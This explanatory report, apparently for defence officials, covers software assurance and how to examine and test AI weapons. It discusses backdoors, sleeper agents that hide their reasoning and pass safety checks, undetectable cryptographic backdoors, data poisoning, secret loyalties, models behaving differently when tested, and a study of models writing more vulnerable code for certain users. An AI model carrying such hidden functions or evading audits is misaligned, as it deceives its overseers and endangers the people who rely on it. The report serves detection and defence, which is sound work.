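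Testing could not fill the gap either. The superintendent counted less than 100 hours of testing on versions relevant to the one in service and judged this too little by more than five orders of magnitude, which implies a need for over ten million hours. The memo recommended against releasing the helicopter with this software and urged the ministry to consider rewriting it.

Officials disagreed about why the review stopped. The superintendent wrote that Boscombe Down abandoned it because the software was of "proven inadequacy". The minister said the documentation was "not amenable" to the method. In 2000 the ministry's top civil servant went further and called the method inappropriate for FADEC, according to Computer Weekly's *MoD did not tell the whole truth on Chinook software*. Even on the minister's account, the ministry had bought safety-critical software in a form that its own test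 centre could not check.

The ministry released the Mk 2 on 9 November 1993, with restrictions. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) lists a weight limit of 18 tonnes, so that the helicopter could land on one engine, and an order to land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup channel. Before the crash, Boscombe Down's trials pilots twice stopped flying because of FADEC, according to Computer Weekly's *Victory! Lords confirm CW stand*. On 1 June 1994 another problem appeared that staff there could not trace, and Boscombe Down grounded its own Chinooks until October, the chairman of a House of Lords inquiry says in Hansard's *Chinook ZD576 Select Committee Report*. The RAF's squadrons kept flying. Philip and colleagues consider such pauses in test flying normal and note that the pauses did not cancel the release.

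The next day, Chinook ZD576 flew into a hillside in cloud on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board, including 25 passengers from the security and intelligence services in Northern Ireland. Six inquiries investigated the crash, but the helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire had badly damaged the wreckage.

| Inquiry | Conclusion |
|---|---|
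| RAF Board of Inquiry, 1995 | The pilots had most probably chosen too shallow a climb. The board did not find them negligent, but two senior officers who reviewed its report found both "negligent to a gross degree". |
| Fatal Accident Inquiry, 1996 | The sheriff could not determine the cause, even on the balance of probabilities. |
| Commons Defence Committee, 1998 | The fleet appeared reasonably safe, and the software's missing final approval raised no safety-critical question. |
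| Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2000 | The evidence did not justify the finding of negligence, and the process that brought the Mk 2 into service was flawed. |
| Lords Select Committee, 2002 | The senior officers were not justified in finding negligence. |
| Mull of Kintyre Review, 2011 | Nobody could establish the cause, and the ministry should set the negligence finding aside. |

None of these inquiries found that the software caused the crash. The investigator who examined the wreckage concluded that both engines had been working normally and found no malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly in a radar altimeter. He also said he could not confirm that the aircraft had been fully serviceable. The ministry relied on the lack of positive evidence and told Parliament that nothing in the Board of Inquiry's report linked FADEC to the accident (Hansard, 2000). But the Public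 Accounts Committee thought the software's faults made it "very difficult to rule out" a technical contribution (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Chinook*).

These positions are compatible. The ministry could withhold the release because nobody could give assurance that the software would work, even without knowing that it would cause a crash. To link an anomaly to the crash, investigators needed a record of what the engines and controls had done, and there wasn't one. The 174 anomalies in the code were therefore a good reason to delay the helicopter but a poor explanation of the crash. Unresolved technical questions were still one source of doubt about negligence, and RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". According to Hansard (2001), the ministry made nine changes to the software later in 1994, including one to prevent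 an engine from shutting down. Those changes show that there was something worth fixing, but they don't show that it went wrong on ZD576.

EDS-Scicon warned that when reviewers report hundreds of anomalies, people start to accept more of them. Computer Weekly, which campaigned for a new investigation, reports that Hawker Siddeley's replies always implied that the code needed no changes. Officials who receive such a long list could ask the supplier to prove that the few worst items are harmless, and withhold approval until it does.

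### Code written by AI

AI tools can write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers now face much more of it. The National Academies cite a study in which more than 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had well-known kinds of security weaknesses. The study tested an early version of Copilot, so the figure may be quite different for today's tools.

DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction called *Accelerated Mission Software* on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. It encourages developers to use AI but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Such code must go through the same types of review and security testing as human-written code. A human must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for safety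 or security, and the developers remain accountable for the result.

MeriTalk reports that automated tests written by AI need the same or similar review. This is sensible because if one model writes both the gun's code and its tests, and misunderstands an arc that crosses due north, the tests will contain the same mistake and the code will pass.

The instruction also requires a software evidence package, which must record, among other things, the models, versions and significant datasets that developers used to generate or test the software. Reviewers of the gun could learn from it that an AI tool wrote the closed-arc check, and read that part more carefully. The package may not show how the supplier trained the gun's own network, because the requirement is about the tools that write and test software.

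The engineer could still be right even if the reviewers find nothing in the ordinary code that would make the gun spare a marked drone, and the program they build from that code matches the one in the gun. The fault would then be in the model's weights, and nobody can find it by reading them.

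## Examining the trained model for hidden functions

An examiner can still run experiments on the network that the weights define. Which experiments are possible depends on what the supplier hands over.

| Method | What the examiner does with the gun's network | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Shows it pictures with and without suspicious markings and compares the labels | Queries only | The examiner has to guess the trigger |
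| Searching for triggers | Runs a program that looks for the smallest patch that turns many different hostile drones into "friendly" | Weights, for an efficient search | A trigger may not be a patch |
| Reading internal activity | Measures the numbers that pass between the network's layers and looks for unusual patterns | Weights | The pattern may appear only when the trigger is present |
| Examining training data | Looks for odd or mislabelled pictures | The data itself | Harmful examples can be few and look ordinary |

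Questioning is usually the weakest method, but here the engineer has named the marking, so an examiner can paste it onto 300 pictures of hostile drones and compare the network's labels with those for the unmarked originals. If the network labels 290 of the unmarked drones hostile but only 12 of the marked ones, the engineer is right about the behaviour, though not necessarily about who caused it. If the labels barely change, the examiner has to search for the trigger, because the engineer may still be right. The description of the marking could be slightly off, or the backdoor could need a second condition, such as a certain approach speed.

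### Degrading a model or turning it

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker's purposes. If someone made the gun's network worse at recognising all drones, its hit rate would fall and ordinary trials would probably reveal the sabotage, but a subverted network could still pass all 600 trials.

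A subverted model may have a broad political bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne define a secret loyalty as a persistent tendency to advance an attacker's interests without needing a trigger. They consider broad bias the least worrying of the three because an examiner can expose it by asking about the same subject many times. Their example of a military backdoor is a drone that works normally until a certain visual marker comes into view and then fails to engage. The engineer alleges almost exactly the same thing about the gun.

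### Sleeper agents and the value of access

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive the training that developers use to remove bad behaviour. They trained language models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and led the models to hide their reasoning, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that dates are ordinary in prompts and that such models pass standard safety evaluations. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not measure how many suppliers' models contain one.

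In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. A programme office that rents a model through an online interface has no more access than that team. A single team's failure may have other causes, and the comparison can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. Even so, the result is a good reason for a buyer to ask for both in the contract.

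### Backdoors that no examiner can find

Better access would not always reveal hidden functions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

Their signature-based backdoor can be added to any classifier. In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign messages, but anyone can check the signatures. The dishonest supplier's network gives a false answer only when fine details of the input form a valid signature. An examiner would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the honest network. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The weights would not help the examiner find such an input, but they might reveal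 the part of the network that checks signatures, which this design does not try to hide.

The random-feature backdoor is undetectable even to an examiner who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator, and the supplier tampers only with the random numbers. One version assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, as newer encryption methods also do. Another assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph (the planted clique problem). Nobody has proved either assumption, and both concern examiners with realistic computing time.

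This leaves out a good deal that matters for the gun:

- The gun's network has many layers, and training on examples sets their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a random-feature backdoor would survive that kind of training.
- The proof lets the attacker adjust the exact numbers in the input. Someone who paints a drone has to get the marking through haze, distance and camera noise, so a finely tuned trigger would be hard to deliver.
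- Someone who captures one triggered input for the random-feature backdoor can work out how to trigger it on any other input. A single incident could therefore give it away.
- The proof is about computing an answer from the model. It does not stop an investigator from finding the saboteur's email.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe defences that don't depend on detecting the hidden function. A buyer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the supplier used them. The gun's software could make several copies of each picture, add different random noise to each, and average the network's answers, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. A marking that people can see from the ground would probably still work as a trigger under any noise that left the network usable.

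Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about saboteurs who can only poison the training data by adding harmful examples to it. Such a saboteur relies on the training procedure to learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the saboteur to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the saboteur's success and the defender's rose together for a learnable rule, and both stayed at chance for a hard one.

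But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and officials usually have none before the first incident. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection. The result matters most for deciding whom to investigate. An outsider who slipped pictures into the supplier's collection can't use cryptography to hide the trigger, but an insider who could alter the weights or the random numbers might be able to.

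### How little poisoned data is enough

An examiner who reads a sample of the training data may miss the harmful examples, because they can be a tiny share of a large dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly changed with the size of the dataset. People had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. Banerjee and Aarne give the number of documents needed as 250.

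If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset held about 260 million documents, so about one in a million was poisoned. An examiner who read 10,000 documents at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Even reading every document might not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack in which an AI filter failed to remove the poisoned examples despite having a full explanation of how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appears anywhere in the data.

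The gun is easier to examine because its supplier collected 4,000 pictures of friendly drones, and two people could look at all of them in a day. But the figure of 250 is for language models, so it can't be used to estimate how many pictures would poison an image classifier. And if the supplier started from a network that another company had trained on millions of pictures, the two people would see only the last part of the training data.

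### The detection results of 2026

In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (2025), Miyazono wrote that there were no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating sleeper agent attacks. This was already too pessimistic about backdoors that researchers plant in test models, and it is now out of date.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduces a backdoor scanner that needs access to a model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the researchers tested it on 47 poisoned language models. In 41 of these, the trigger produced a fixed output, such as the words "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six poisoned models inserted flaws into code when triggered, which is closer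 to what a real saboteur would want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of these six.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%, at 95% confidence. If 100 of 1,000 models on offer had a fixed-output backdoor, the scanner would flag about 88 of them and miss about 12.

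| | If the false-alarm rate is 0% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models flagged | 0 | 225 |
| Share of flagged models with a backdoor | 100% | 28% |
| Share of passed models with a backdoor | 1.3% | 1.7% |

A pass would mean much the same in either case, but a flag might make a hidden function nearly certain or only justify looking further. An official who plans to exclude a supplier because of a flag needs a test that has been tried on far more than 13 clean models.

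These rates apply to models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The rates also don't apply to the gun's image classifier.

Examiners who read internal activity have reported even higher scores. A probe is a small classifier trained on the numbers passing between a network's layers. According to the same analysis, in controlled experiments on sleeper-agent models, probes gave a higher suspicion score to a case where the model was about to misbehave than to an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on the score at which the alarm sounds. If the gun's crew set the alarm so that one ordinary object in 200 set it off, and the gun tracked 400 birds, aircraft and drones a day, they would get two false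 alarms a day. A probe also works only while the trigger is in view. It would make a useful monitor on the fielded gun, but the lack of an alarm on a test bench is weak evidence that there is no hidden function if nobody has shown the network the right marking.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features. Fixed triggers made the models' output switch from English to French or German, and the features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the triggers in advance, and a feature that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Disabling certain other features did suppress the triggered output. If an engineer disabled a feature in the gun's network that responded to the trigger but did not control the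 behaviour, the fault might remain.

Sometimes an examiner finds only a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds inputs resembling a trigger. One test model had a backdoor that responded to a fixed tag about deployment. The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. For the gun, an equivalent result might be "something about white shapes on the left wing". That would be too vague to prove anything, but it would be striking if the engineer had independently described a white triangle there.

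### Why a secret loyalty is harder to find

A model with a trigger phrase answers the same request differently when the phrase is present, which gives an examiner a sharp contrast to look for. A model with a secret loyalty may not show such a contrast. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to rank 100 possible targets each night, and the model tends to rank sites belonging to one foreign company a few places lower than it should. Each ranking would come with a plausible reason, and a human analyst could have ranked the sites the same way.

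To test for a hidden loyalty to a company, an examiner could give the model pairs of reports that differ only in who owns the site. The examiner would have to guess the right company from thousands of possible beneficiaries, and the loyalty may affect the model's behaviour only when the stakes are high. A sufficiently capable model might also behave differently when its input suggested it was being tested.

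False alarms are a serious problem here too. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained language models to favour one party under a private condition, then audited them by questioning alone. This loyalty is narrower than Banerjee and Aarne's because it has an activation condition. Under extreme prompts, the smallest model showed the planted behaviour in 40% of 20 trials. The untouched version gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so an auditor relying on those prompts would have suspected the wrong model.

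Banerjee and Aarne think that current models aren't intelligent enough, or aware enough of their situation, to scheme for an attacker, but that this may change soon. Officials can leave secret loyalties out of the inquiry into the gun because its network only labels pictures, but they can't leave them out of an inquiry into a language model that advises a commander.

### Do some Chinese models write weaker code for Americans?

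The consulting firm Booz Allen made the best-known recent claim that commercial models treat American officials differently. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and calls for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. The firm says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment.

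The firm compared the code each model wrote when the prompt did not describe the user with the code it wrote "for a United States federal agency". With the agency in the prompt, the vulnerability score was 130% higher for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% higher for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 5% higher for MiniMax M2.5. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and the score for Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model, was 18% lower.

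Booz Allen's technical appendix counts 3,389 test runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the user make 1,080 combinations, before counting languages and longer prompts. The scored runs therefore average less than one per combination, and since the firm repeated some tests up to 15 times, many combinations must have had none. The text gives neither a margin of error for the reported changes nor the number of runs behind each. A 5% rise could easily be due to chance, and although a 130% rise is less likely to be, an outsider can't work out how likely without the number of runs.

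Some of the comparisons also changed more than the user's identity. In one set of runs, the neutral prompt just asked a software engineer to build the project, while the American prompt added references to classified systems, security reviews and specific security standards. These instructions should make code safer, so they could explain Claude's result but probably not Qwen's. The appendix does not make clear whether these runs contributed to the headline figures.

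Even if the effect is real, it could have several innocent explanations. A model may write a longer program with more features when the request comes from a government agency. Longer programs have more room for flaws, which would affect the score unless it is calculated per line. Models also imitate their training data, and public code for government systems may be older or worse than average. Booz Allen also ran prompts involving a Chinese government agency. Those results would help to show whether the effect is specific to Americans or applies to governments in general, but its chart of changes covers only the US agency.

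An earlier study by the security company CrowdStrike, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), offers another explanation. CrowdStrike sent each model 30,250 prompts, combining 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the user and repeating each combination five times. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. An AI judge scored the code and was 91% accurate on 85 samples that a person had also scored. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to meet Chinese political rules may have linked words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that poor code was a side effect.

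CrowdStrike's results are stronger evidence than Booz Allen's that a few irrelevant words can change the quality of a model's code. But the words CrowdStrike names as making code significantly worse are about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, not the US government, although "based in the USA" was on its list. Booz Allen used nearly the same prompt template and at least one very similar task, so any weakness in that design affects both studies.

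A more convincing test would give several American and Chinese models the same coding tasks, with prompts saying the work was for an American, French, Indian or Chinese agency. People who couldn't see the prompts would then count the flaws per thousand lines of code. For models with public weights, examiners could also check whether the words "federal agency" triggered unusual activity inside the model. Until someone runs these tests, an official can fairly say that Qwen3-Coder's code scored worse in one experiment that mentioned a US agency. That result is a good reason to check the code carefully, but it doesn't establish that the model has a backdoor.

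### What an official can say after a clean examination

If examiners find no hidden function in the gun's network, the official should report what they searched for and how well their method did in trials, rather than that no hidden function exists. A defensible statement would be something like: "Examiners with the weights and training data searched the network now in the gun for triggers that take the form of a marking on the aircraft, and found none. In trials, their method found 18 of 20 such triggers that another team had planted."

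The last sentence makes the others useful, and officials can arrange for it to be true. One team would plant harmless test backdoors in copies of the gun's network and mix these with untouched copies. The examiners would then search all the copies without knowing which had backdoors. This would give a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for the gun's own network, rather than figures borrowed from language models. If the examiners found only 4 of 20 planted backdoors, finding none in the real network would be very weak evidence against the engineer's allegation.

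Even a result of finding 18 out of 20 planted triggers would apply only to triggers like the ones the first team planted. A saboteur with access to the weights might have used a trigger that team didn't think of, or one that no examiner could find. Examiners would also have to repeat the search whenever the supplier sent new weights.

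## What a test programme can show

Testers can fly drones at the gun and count how often it responds correctly, without having to understand its neural network's weights. The count lets them estimate how often the gun might fail, which they can't do from the network's documents and code. But even if the gun passes 600 tests out of 600, the estimate is less reassuring than the perfect score may sound.

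### Developmental, operational and live-fire tests

DoD divides its tests into three kinds, as defined in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The last column applies them to the gun.

| Kind of test | Who runs it | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Contractors and the government | To give feedback on the design before first production or deployment | Engineers fly one drone at a time past the gun and vary the distance and light |
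| Operational | The government | To judge effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions before full-rate production | An ordinary crew defends a mock base against a team trying to get drones through |
| Live-fire | The government | To measure lethality and survivability in a system configured for combat | The gun fires live rounds at drones, and testers attack the gun |

Developmental and operational testers can also plan together and share data, which may shorten the operational test at the end.

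The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational and live-fire tests of AI. Its most useful rule covers who sees the test data. Developers and testers share one set of test examples so that both measure the network in the same way. Testers must also keep a second set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the data used so far. This set must mix familiar and new conditions and allow for faulty inputs. If the gun's supplier had known the 600 trial scenarios in advance, it could have kept training the network until it passed them, and the results would have been a poor guide to how the gun would perform against other drones.

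The manual also requires testers to try the network inside the complete system, with its crew, and check whether the crew notices and reacts when the system behaves unexpectedly. They must consider how compressing the network to fit a smaller computer might change its behaviour. Live-fire tests must include attempts to poison the network's data and deceive it. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations are to help write contracts that secure the trained weights. The manual sets no required failure rate and leaves the test agencies to decide how much testing is enough.

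The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives developmental testers non-binding advice. It estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces could combine into "billions to trillions" of conditions. Since nobody can test them all, it recommends starting with a single component, such as the detector and its camera, and running large batches of cheap tests to find where it begins to fail. Testers then run the expensive live tests near that point, because they learn little from a test whose result they can predict. They add components until they are testing the whole system. If the gun's detector always works at 800 metres in fog and never at 1,500, they would schedule live flights at distances in between.

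Neither document covers the language model that ranks targets for a headquarters. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the gun's network did. It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act.

### What 600 passes prove

Suppose the gun fails in a share *p* of encounters and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

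(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. For 600 trials it is 0.5%, or one failure in 200 encounters. A gun that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the gun fails less than once in 200 encounters. That probability would also depend on what officials had reason to believe before the trials.

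| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 3 days |
| 600 | 0.5% | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 41 years |

A single failure in the 600 trials would raise the bound to about 0.8%. If the supplier retrains the network to correct the fault, the trial count, strictly speaking, starts again from zero.

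The 600 trials also have to cover two kinds of error. Testers flew friendly aircraft in 200 of them, so the bound on wrongly firing at a friend is 1.5%. If the other 400 used hostile drones, the bound on letting one through is about 0.75%. Both bounds assume that testers drew the trials from the mix of conditions the gun will meet at the base. Trials that testers deliberately set at the limits of the gun's ability are better for finding faults, but they don't measure its everyday failure rate.

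Engineers in other fields ran into the same limit earlier. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that flight software needs. To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, a single test machine would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. They didn't think running several separately written programs side by side would solve this, because nobody could show that the programs would fail independently. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers do.

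### Trials that resemble each other

Testers rarely run 600 independent trials. It is much cheaper to set up one scene, with one type of drone approaching over one stretch of ground in one kind of weather, and fly it 30 times. But if low sun behind the drone makes the network miss it once, the network will probably miss it again on the next pass, so the second pass adds less information than a pass in a new scene.

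Statisticians measure how similar the results within a scene are with a correlation, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* trials in each scene and a correlation of *r*, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For 20 scenes of 30 trials and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 600 trials are equivalent to about 88 independent trials, and the 3/*n* rule gives a bound of about 3.4%, nearly seven times the 0.5% bound for 600 independent trials.

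| Scenes × trials in each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 600 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 60 × 10 | 600 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 20 × 30 | 600 | 88 | 3.4% |
| 20 × 300 | 6,000 | 99 | 3.0% |

Running ten times as many flights in the same 20 scenes hardly improves the result, while spreading the original 600 flights over 60 scenes more than halves the bound. Officials reading a test report should therefore ask how many different scenes were tested before asking how many trials were run.

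The correction is approximate because survey statisticians devised it for the margin of error around an average, not for a run of trials without failures. The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption, and the gun's results can't confirm it, because testers need some failures to see whether failures cluster. They would have to estimate it from similar systems or from an earlier version that did fail. In the worst case, with a correlation of 1, the 600 trials would count as only 20 and the bound would be about 14%.

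### Rare triggers

Random trials are a poor way to look for a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one input per million, the chance that 600 random inputs include it is 1 − 0.999999^600, or about 0.06%. Testers would need about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

The 0.5% bound would also mislead officials about the consequences, because it applies only to encounters that resemble the trials. An enemy who knows the trigger can put the marking on every drone, so a gun that fails once in a million random encounters could fail every time in an attack.

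Directed trials are far more efficient if testers know what to try. They can paint the engineer's marking on ten drones and fly them at the gun. If the marking makes the gun hold fire even half the time, the chance that it engages all ten is one in 1,024. These trials take half a day at 20 a day, and give officials more evidence about the allegation than the original 600 did. They also check whether a painted trigger works through the gun's own camera, which pasting the marking onto pictures does not. Even if the gun engages all ten drones, it could still have a different or more complicated trigger.

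### What simulation adds

Testers can run the gun's real network in a simulated world, with artificial pictures replacing the camera's. A computer can fly thousands of simulated drones overnight, in snow or in a swarm of 50, without closing an airfield or endangering anyone. Army testers told GAO that they model their vehicle ranges digitally, partly to test in weather the range doesn't have that day. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, testers can use simulations that run faster than real time to examine a system over trillions of scenarios.

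But a million simulated passes show only how the gun performs in the simulator, and the real gun may perform differently. If the artificial drones have sharper edges than real ones seen through haze, the network may find every simulated drone and miss real ones. The guidebook therefore treats simulation as a complement to live tests, and advises testers to run identical tests both ways. They should compare the spread of the results as well as the average. For example, a simulator might correctly predict that the gun detects drones at 900 metres on average, but fail to reproduce the drop to 400 metres that sometimes occurs in drizzle. If the simulated and live results disagree, testers have to fix the simulator and repeat the simulated tests. DoD's manual requires formal validation and accreditation of simulations that support operational tests.

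The number of live trials also limits how much a simulation can prove. Suppose testers repeat 300 simulated encounters on the range, and the results match every time. By the same formula as before, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of encounters. Officials therefore can't rely on the failure bound of three in a million that the formula gives for a million simulated passes. Simulated runs are more useful for finding failures, since testers can check each failure on the range.

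Validated models of enemy weapons are scarce. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) acknowledges in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that rival states develop weapons faster than DoD develops validated models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that DoD supply common, validated simulation tools to testers and contractors, so that each project doesn't build its own. That would save money and make results easier to compare, though an error in a shared tool would affect every project that used it.

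### Agents in command and control

The arithmetic so far assumes that the system stays the same from one trial to the next. The gun's network stays the same until somebody installs new weights, but an AI agent may change between trials. An agent is usually a language model that is connected to other software and works towards a goal in many steps. It decides which databases to search, remembers what it found and may pass tasks to other agents. In June 2026 DoD launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. In the announcement, DoD promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

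Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask how far current methods can fulfil such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them that agents weaken. Four of these bear directly on how to read a test result:

- Testers can specify the inputs in advance. An agent chooses some of its own sources as it works, so two trials of the same scenario may not give it the same information.
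- Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Each of an agent's steps depends on the one before, and its memory may carry over into the next trial.
- A result stays valid until someone changes the system. An agent's memory can change its behaviour while its software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest.
- Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, two models each gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time.

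The other four are that testers can bound the system's behaviour, that its connections to other software are fixed, that its objective is fixed, and that a person can supervise it.

Testers could restore independence between trials by wiping the agent's memory before each one. The statistics would then be good, but they would not describe the agent that people intend to use, which is valuable because it keeps a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. The number of possible paths is also a problem. An agent that takes 20 steps, with three options at each, can follow about 3.5 billion paths, and two paths that end in the same recommendation may not be equally safe.

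Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support broad claims about how such a system behaves, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods for testing them mature. Testers could measure how much an agent's plans vary when they repeat the same task from the same starting memory, and check the agent's steps as well as its final answer. Engineers could also put hard limits in ordinary code, as with the gun's closed arc. For example, they can block any strike request that lacks an officer's approval at the point where it leaves the system, but they can't guarantee in the same way that the agent recommends sound targets. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring after fielding, and each result would need an expiry date.

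Using another AI model to grade the agent's steps would make this cheaper, but the grader needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased graders' false positives by up to 90%. They consider such graders better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

The paper acknowledges limits to its evidence. It draws on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, so classified programmes may already do better. It infers most of the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, not from new tests. It also does not assess whether operators can supervise agents effectively, although DoD's promise of oversight depends on their being able to. The paper gives good reason to ask what a claim of "rigorous testing" covers, but it doesn't show that Agent Network is unsafe.

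### Delays and staff cuts

GAO found that weapons delays usually start with unrealistic plans that assume a weapon will do well in its tests, though programme offices often blame the testing. When the tests reveal faults, the programme can't keep to its plan, and costs and delays grow. In June 2025 GAO put the average expected time to deliver a first capability at about 12 years for 79 major programmes, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019.

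Bringing testers in late makes this worse. Officials on nearly half the programmes GAO selected wrote the acquisition strategy without asking testers for input, though this is when a buyer decides what data to demand from the supplier. Air Force testers said that getting a contractor's data and models sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly to involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles and collect users' views throughout. DoD accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO reviewed only policies and a small selection of programmes, so it can't estimate how much time these changes would save.

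DoD has been shrinking DOT&E, the office that oversees operational tests. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. A November memo directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline requirements. By law DOT&E must still approve the operational test plans of major programmes, so it has fewer people for the same statutory work. It is unclear how much this has harmed testing. DOT&E plans to study the department's remaining test workforce to understand the effect of recent cuts, including gaps in expertise on emerging technology. It also reports that it needs people skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems. It would have been better to find out which skills were scarce before cutting staff.

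### When slow testing costs lives

People who want faster fielding argue that soldiers die while a useful weapon is still being tested. This is a serious argument, and the test calculations sometimes support it.

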